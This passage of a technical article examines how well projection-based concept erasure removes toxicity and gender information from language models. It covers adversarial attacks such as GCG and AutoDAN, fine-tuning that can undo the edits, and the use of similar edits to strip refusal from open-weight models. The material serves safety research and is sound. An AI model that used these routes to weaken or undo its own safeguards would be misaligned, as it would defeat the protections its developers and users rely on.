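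Deleting the toxic component also doesn't push the model away from toxicity. In another experiment, Duan and colleagues flipped the signs of hidden units' activity so that the feed-forward blocks pushed against the toxic direction, and toxicity fell almost to zero. They didn't report perplexity for this test. Flipping so many signs may have ruined the text, which would also lower the toxicity score.

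### Concepts that averages miss

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't detect the concept, and the later layers of a language model aren't linear. Suppose toxic texts have the vectors (1, 1) and (-1, -1), and harmless texts have (1, -1) and (-1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. A later block can still separate the groups by whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

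An orthogonal projection can remove this kind of encoding if it deletes the right direction. Removing the second coordinate leaves both groups with the values 1 and -1, which erases the distinction between them and anything else that coordinate encoded. The right direction is hard to find because the averages don't reveal it.

ProFS has an advantage here because it ignores the signs of the differences between paired texts. If each toxic text is paired with the harmless one that has the same first coordinate, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, -2). Their average is zero, but their top singular vector is (0, 1), the direction to delete. ProFS could miss this direction if the pairs were less closely matched.

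*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by choosing an orthogonal projection that matches the groups' distributions, not only their averages. The projection still preserves distances within the remaining subspace. The method assumes that a single subspace contains all the information about the concept.

### When a classifier finds the wrong direction

Fabien Roger, then at the organisation SaferAI, tested whether the gender directions that classifiers find in GPT-J are the ones that the model uses. The test uses two sentences that differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". It combines the first sentence's component along a candidate direction with everything else from the second sentence's vector. If the direction holds all the gender information that the model uses, the model should continue as if it had read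 the first sentence. For the word "pink", the score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{mixed}} - p_{\text{his}}}{p_{\text{her}} - p_{\text{his}}},$$

which is 1 if the direction carries the whole effect and 0 if it carries none.

Directions from ordinary classifiers did almost as badly as the difference between the output embeddings of "she" and "he". RLACE, which searches for the direction whose removal most confuses a classifier, did much better. Its direction also worked on harder sentences and, to some extent, on French ones, although it was learned only from English sentences.

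An earlier experiment on the 48-layer version of GPT-2 shows how much of a concept can remain after researchers set the component along one direction to its median value, about halfway through the model. The last column gives how strongly the model's choice between "he" and "she" depended on the gender in the prompt, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum).

| Direction removed from GPT-2 | Accuracy of a new gender classifier | Effect of gender on the pronoun |
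|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.87 |
| Found by an ordinary classifier | 90% | 0.82 |
| Found by RLACE | about 50% | 0.73 |

After the RLACE edit, a linear classifier could predict gender only at chance, yet 84% of the original gender effect on the model's pronouns remained. The direction did influence the pronouns, since reversing the component instead of removing it changed the effect to -0.29. But the model could evidently use gender in other ways, so the classifier's failure was poor evidence that the concept had been removed.

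The earlier LEACE example shows why a classifier's direction can be the wrong one to delete. The toxic texts had the vectors (1, 2) and (-1, 0), and the harmless ones had (1, 0) and (-1, -2). The direction (-1, 1) separates the groups perfectly, but deleting it only moves the toxic average from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and the harmless average from (0, -1) to (-0.5, -0.5), so 71% of the distance between them remains. Deleting (0, 1), the direction from one average to the other, makes the two averages equal.

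The lead developer of both RLACE and the classifier-based method replied that the GPT-2 result had surprised the developers too. They had set out to prove that the best way to remove a concept is to delete the directions that best predict it, but found that this is false for classification. Another commenter suggested that borderline examples largely determine which direction a classifier picks, because many directions can separate the groups almost equally well.

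Roger ran the tests on a family of models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. The difference between the groups' averages worked nearly as well as RLACE and took far less computation. This is encouraging for ProFS and GLOSS, which also start from differences between texts instead of a classifier.

Roger also trained a direction to score well on the mixing test, but later became less enthusiastic about this method. The method worked much worse on web text with swapped names and pronouns, and deleting the gender direction didn't consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. The best direction also changed gradually from layer to layer, so a direction taken from one layer can miss much of the concept in another.

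### Different directions with the same effect

Researchers often check a direction by adding it to the residual stream and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this can't identify a unique direction. For small changes, adding *v* shifts the word scores by roughly *Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the stream. If $v_0$ is a vector that later layers ignore, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

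$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and adding either vector gives the same result.

Their theorem concerns added vectors, and the problem is worse for deleted ones. Suppose that later layers measure toxicity by reading only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, and that the model writes toxicity as (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, -0.8) raises that coordinate by the same 0.6. Deleting (0.6, 0.8) removes the toxicity, but deleting (0.6, -0.8) leaves (0.77, 0.58), which increases the toxicity that later layers read from 0.6 to 0.77. A direction that passes a steering test can therefore be the wrong one to project out.

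To test the argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they compared steering along the average difference between 50 pairs of prompts with steering along the direction of greatest variation in the same data. The two directions had cosines between -0.54 and 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the directions were partly opposed and the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

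These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The main comparisons don't report the effect of steering itself on the same scale, and two vectors that both had very little effect would also look equivalent. Similar trait scores don't imply similar output either. In Qwen, adding a vector orthogonal to the steering vector and equal in length changed the word scores 85–105% as much as steering did, so those vectors clearly affected later layers even though the trait classifiers' scores barely changed.

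### Adversarial prompts

Since the edit applies to every prompt, it should offer some protection against prompts designed to produce toxic text. Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS on three Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, which use the model's gradients to search for text that produces the unwanted response. AutoDAN is also designed to keep that text readable.

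GLOSS substantially lowered toxicity under both attacks in all three models, and the largest model was the most resistant to them. The paper shows the scores only in a bar chart without printed values, so it is hard to say how much toxicity remained or compare the results with those on ordinary prompts.

It also doesn't specify whether the attacks targeted the edited models or the originals. An attack tuned to the original model may fail on the edited one simply because the weights have changed. A determined attacker would tune the prompt to the edited model and look for ways around the edit, such as attention, the unedited layers or abusive language without swear words.

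Duan and colleagues conclude that GLOSS impairs harmful generation "regardless of the sophistication of the input manipulation". The algebra supports this claim only for the edited blocks and the removed directions. The claim is too strong for the whole model, because the edited models still produce a lot of toxic text on ordinary prompts.

### Fine-tuning after the edit

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether brief fine-tuning brings the behaviour back after ProFS, GLOSS or DAMA. The algebra suggests that it could. If *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to an edited block's output, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes *W'* to $W' - \eta\,g a^\top$. The block's ability to write along *v* is then

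$$v^\top(W' - \eta\,g a^\top) = -\eta\,(v \cdot g)\,a^\top.$$

The edit does not prevent later training from restoring the deleted direction *v*. A training update has no component along *v* only if the gradient is at right angles to *v* or the hidden activity is zero.

The change needed to undo the edit is also small, because the deleted part, $W - W' = V(V^\top W)$, has a rank of at most *k*, the number of removed directions. LoRA could therefore restore the original matrix exactly with a rank of 2 for ProFS in GPT-2 medium or 8 for GLOSS in Qwen3-8B, whereas DAMA's edit to LLaMA 7B would need up to 256. Training might not find that exact solution, but it could bring toxicity back without it, for example by making the unedited matrices contribute more toxicity.

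Results from related methods suggest that concepts removed by projection may be recoverable. Retraining restored much of the knowledge that PISCES had erased. In image generators, *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) restored erased concepts with light fine-tuning. It attributes their return to edits that suppress a concept only for certain prompts. Projection doesn't share this weakness because it applies to every input.

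*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tried to restore Van Gogh's style in versions of Stable Diffusion, each edited by one of six methods to remove it. The researchers froze each edited model and trained only a rank-4 LoRA addition for 100 steps. The erasure rate, which falls as the style reappears, dropped to between 1.5% and 18.5% for four methods and from 99% to zero for the paper's own method. Only AdvUnlearn kept most of its effect, with its rate falling from 92% to 72.5%.

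Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when the training data doesn't involve it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks trained on logic clauses and found that fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could restore an erased one. The weights consistently moved along the same line as during the erasure, which random drift alone wouldn't explain. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test projection edits after harmless fine-tuning as well as toxic fine-tuning.

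Developers who fine-tune an edited model can repeat the projection afterwards, which takes little compute. This removes any part of the direction that has returned to the edited matrices, but not what the rest of the network has learned. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because other people can fine-tune the model without repeating the projection. The same kind of edit can also weaken safeguards such as refusal in open-weight models, as Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024.
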